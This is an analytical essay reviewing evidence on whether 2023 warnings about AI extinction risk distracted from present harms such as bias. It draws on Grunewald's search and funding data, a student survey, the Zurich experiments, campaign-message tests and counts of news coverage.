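Few of the people who argued in 2023 over whether extinction warnings were a distraction offered any measurements. Erich Grunewald complained about this in December 2023 and then looked for evidence himself. He worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the safety side than the ethics side. A small student survey appeared at about the same time. Researchers later ran three large experiments and a test of campaign messages, and made several counts of news articles.

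### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

Grunewald looked first at policy. He reasoned that if the warnings had crowded out present harms, President Biden's executive order might have ignored those harms, and it did not. Members of Congress also introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, privacy technology and electoral interference between June and November 2023, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. At the Bletchley Park summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence of crowding out but gave it less weight than the executive order, because he thought an international meeting had good reason to focus on global dangers.

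He then looked at Google searches since January 2022 for four subjects, five well-known critics and five organisations. He compared the months just after ChatGPT's release with the months after existential risk became front-page news. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series normally varies. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation, and searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by the same amount.

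Growing interest in AI generally could explain those rises, so Grunewald built a simple statistical model to separate that interest from interest in existential risk. For 10 of the 14 search topics, he found no effect distinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk went up by one standard deviation, searches for Emily Bender went up by 0.4 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, by 0.3. Searches for "copyright" went down by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

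Grunewald named copyright as the only possible exception to his conclusion that the warnings had not reduced interest in present harms, though he noted that the word covers far more than AI. But his range of plausible values for "AI ethics", from −0.24 to −0.02, also lies entirely below zero. Both increases were in searches for critics, and both decreases were in searches for subjects. Perhaps the warnings led reporters to ask the critics for a response, which made the critics better known without making the public more curious about what they studied. Four results are too few to establish that. The model is also fragile, because it works only if no factor he left out affected both kinds of search at once, and a televised hearing on AI could easily have done so. It also implied that interest in existential risk slightly reduced interest in Paul Christiano, who is known for working on it.

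The critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023 than before. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump around then. The warnings did not stop these critics from gaining an audience, but someone who follows Bender to enjoy an argument about extinction may never read her views on data workers.

Foundation grants to three groups grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two years. The MacArthur Foundation gave AI for the People $200,000 in 2021 and $350,000 in 2023, each over two years.

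These grants make a sudden loss of funding unlikely, at least for these groups. Grunewald pointed out that foundations take months to decide, so a change of mood in May might not have affected their choices by August. He added that the MacArthur grants might have come before the spring. A more basic problem with this evidence is that Ford and MacArthur were already committed to this kind of work. Scott Alexander argued that donors devoted to one cause are unlikely to move their money to another. That applies equally to donors who care about bias and those who fear extinction. A government research agency with one budget for AI would be a better test.

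Grunewald's last piece of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism, which he found unconvincing. People who reject the distraction argument sometimes say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or the loss of birds. Grunewald thought that few environmentalists cared only about current damage, and that those few did complain about the attention given to climate change. Their complaint might even be justified, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Its share of deaths had fallen over three decades, but it could have fallen even if climate change had drawn attention away from it. He concluded that one has to examine each case separately, so the comparison provides little evidence about AI.

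Grunewald called each strand of evidence weak but thought that together they gave "some reason" to believe the warnings had not, so far, reduced attention to present harms. He later added that he no longer considered the question important. He wrote that if people agreed on how likely extinction was, they would no longer argue about distraction, and that while they disagree so strongly, no amount of data on attention will settle the argument. He is probably right about the two sides, but a minister who has to set an agenda next month can't wait for them to agree, and would benefit from knowing whether adding extinction is likely to push something else off.

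### A survey of 82 students

Daniel Friedrich reached a similar conclusion that December in a preprint on whether AI safety and AI ethics are "memetic rivals", meaning ideas that spread by displacing each other. He did the project for a course on AI governance and had four weeks to complete it. He surveyed 82 people, asking some about AI safety first and others about bias first. If thinking about one subject pushes out the other, people who had just answered questions about AI safety should have cared less about bias.

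Answering questions about either AI safety or bias first did not lower people's ratings of how significant the other problem was, or their support for policies and research funding to address it. Those who answered the safety questions first were somewhat more supportive of policies against bias. People who worried more about one problem also tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match.

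With three ratings and two orders, Friedrich tested for an effect six times and found one. If the order of the questions made no difference, a result like that would still turn up about a quarter of the time. A sample of 82 could also easily miss a modest decline in concern. Reading a few survey questions about AI safety is also a much weaker experience than living through the spring of 2023.

Friedrich also described how a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own version of the pause letter, even though they were sceptical of the original's warnings about existential risk. He thought their letter might have sped up the European Union's AI Act. If so, politicians used alarm about the future to pass rules that mostly concern existing uses of AI. The Act was already well advanced by then, so it is hard to know how much difference their letter made.

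### The Zurich experiments

By far the largest test was *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They called the claim they were testing the "distraction hypothesis" and cited *Nature*'s editorial and the *Scientific American* article by Bender and Alex Hanna among their sources for the dispute.

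The first experiment, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

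Participants then rated statements about AI's benefits, its existential risks, and its immediate risks, including bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how much it matters, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The third experiment included all three questions.

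They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Researchers usually take a P-value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect, but in 69 tests, three or four can be expected to fall below that threshold by chance alone. The study therefore also reported adjusted P-values, which set a higher bar. The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted P-value |
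|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
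| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As expected, the headlines raised people's ratings of existential risk, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction hypothesis were true of individual readers, their ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. Instead, six of the seven estimates for immediate risks rose, and the only change that was clearly statistically significant after adjustment was an increase.

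The exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk expected the impact of immediate risks to be 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold, but there is no real difference between 0.051 and 0.049. The decrease is also about as large, relative to its scale, as the increase in the first experiment, so it is hard to count the increase as a finding and dismiss the decrease as noise.

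The third experiment is the best reason to doubt the decrease. It was larger, and each participant rated all the statements, whereas participants in the earlier experiments rated only one of each kind. Impact was estimated to rise slightly. Judging from the published figures, the margin of error was roughly 0.3 points either way, which rules out a drop as large as the one in May but not a small one. The third experiment also had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect of the headlines that was limited to British readers.

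Hoes and Gilardi describe the results on immediate harms as "mixed" and report no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. This summary is accurate and more cautious than their paper's title.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the two as about equal in impact. This is strange, because the question asked them to suppose the outcome had happened, and the end of humanity would be worse than a rise in misinformation. Some people may have been unable to take extinction seriously even hypothetically, or they may have given everything alarming a high score. Either way, the impact question, which was the only one to show a decrease, seems a poor measure of how much people thought was at stake.

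### What five headlines can tell us

Emma Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments are good evidence against a simple psychological version of the distraction argument, in which hearing about extinction makes a person care less about bias. Nancy Jecker and colleagues had proposed a similar version.

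Most of the critics, however, were complaining about what newspapers printed and governments discussed over many months. The participants read five preselected headlines and answered questions straight away. They did not have to give up reading about biased software to read about extinction, whereas an editor has to decide which stories to run. A person can also rate bias and extinction as equally likely without using up any of a legislature's time or a funder's money.

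By February 2024, all the participants, including the control group, had lived through almost a year of prominent warnings, so the experiments measured only the effect of five more headlines. If the 2023 coverage had already made the public less interested in bias, it would have affected all four groups equally, and comparing them would not reveal the change.

The ratings also don't measure priorities. Someone could still believe that biased hiring software is common but decide that the government should deal with rogue AI first. Hoes and Gilardi asked questions closer to this in their first two experiments, such as whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development and how they ranked different outcomes. But their published test of the distraction hypothesis uses only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

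Narayanan had made the distraction argument in 2023 about both the pause letter and the extinction statement. When the Zurich paper came out, he accepted its result and called it a good opportunity to admit that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. The paper had studied the opinions of individuals, but he thought fears of distraction had also proved mistaken for the coalitions that try to influence policy. His reason was that since Biden's executive order, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they remained reluctant to work together.

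Narayanan follows AI policy closely and was giving up a position he had defended in public, so his judgement carries some weight, though it is a judgement about politics and not a measurement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, calls the question contested. It sets the Zurich result against an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

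### Which warnings move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They work in advocacy and communication: two at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, one at Blue State, a campaign agency, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand regulation.

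They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw a typical message three or four times, alongside different rivals. This method prevents people from scoring everything highly, which may have affected the impact ratings in the Zurich experiments.

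Jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Three messages are also few to represent a theme. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero, the middle of the scale.

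The test cannot show whether attention is zero-sum, because respondents had to pick one of four messages as the most compelling. Each choice of a message about jobs therefore counted against the other three, even if the respondent found all four alarming. Hoes and Gilardi compared people's concern about immediate risks before and after they read about extinction, but this test made no such comparison for concern about jobs.

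The ranking does bear on a different part of the distraction argument. Jecker and others thought catastrophe attracts too much interest for ordinary harms to compete, but it attracted little in this test. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. Grunewald had found a sharp rise in interest in existential risk in the spring of 2023, but he measured each topic against its own past, so a steep rise could represent relatively few searches. If few people look up AI extinction, it is unlikely to be the reason the public ignores other subjects, though it might still occupy ministers.

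Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that people who fear extinction campaign on jobs and children, to create "policy demand" for measures that would also reduce the risk of extinction. This reverses the usual accusation, because people worried about extinction would be drawing attention to present harms for their own purposes. Campaigners for workers or parents might welcome the help, but they might also wonder whether their new allies would lose interest once governments agreed to limit the most advanced models, even if those limits did nothing about layoffs.

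### Counting the news

Several researchers have studied what newspapers printed, which is closer to what the critics complained about. The widest count is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language news articles on AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find those that described harm, which left 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

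Risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles. A third mentioned legal and rights-related risks, with privacy in 13.6 per cent of all articles and discrimination in 13 per cent. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent. An article could count towards several categories. Environmental damage, which "Stochastic Parrots" discussed near the start, appeared in only 1.9 per cent.

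So the press did not abandon present harms for extinction, since discrimination alone got almost twice as many articles. But the figures combine nearly three years of coverage, including eleven months before ChatGPT's release, so they would not reveal whether extinction dominated the front pages for a few weeks in mid-2023. The problem with shares and numbers described earlier also applies, because nobody knows how many articles on discrimination there would have been without the warnings.

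The count also has practical weaknesses. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, because of paywalls, missing pages and similar obstacles. When they checked GPT-4o against 1,060 descriptions of harm that two of them had classified by hand, it put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. They kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the relevant cases, and dropped others, including risks to do with structure and power. The published results contain no figure for the concentration of power, which was among the harms that critics most often said the warnings were hiding.

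*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets both wrote about failures and limits in the safety of AI systems. Left-leaning outlets covered problems such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning ones concentrated on AI that might destroy humanity or escape its control. A researcher who counted all of these as "AI safety" stories could not tell whether one kind had displaced the other. Allaham and colleagues, who had a separate category for existential risk, found it in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. If the warnings did crowd out other stories, they may have done so more in some outlets than in others.

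*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared articles from before and after the chatbot's release. The share containing language about danger, including deception, weapons and crime, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Warning language became up to three times as common. Articles also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which ones. Such phrases don't help either side of the dispute much, because readers can't tell whether to worry about a rogue machine or a faulty benefits system.

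In a small study, *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the debate and opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. People read every article and classed 31 as mainly concerned with short-term risks and 11 with long-term or existential ones. The other 32 did not make risk part of their main argument. After ChatGPT's release, articles on short-term risks increased much more than those on long-term risks.

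This is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings had been displacing coverage of present harms on those pages. However, both studies divide the period at ChatGPT's release in November 2022, six months before the extinction statement. They can show that coverage changed when the chatbot arrived, but they cannot separate its effect from that of the warnings. A better test would compare the weeks before and after 30 May 2023, while allowing for other events in AI at the time.

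The distraction argument appears in the Swedish sample. On 18 February 2023, the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* published a piece accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later, a month before the pause letter, it ran another, whose title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". The warning may well have prompted this second article, about present problems. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the study, had also co-written the second article, so a colleague classified it.

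None of the study's 14 articles by politicians focused on long-term risk. Most made no argument about risk and dealt with neutral aspects of AI. The sample is small, and Bruinsma and colleagues do not measure how the Swedish parliament spent its time, but in these articles attention to extinction did not displace attention to present harms.
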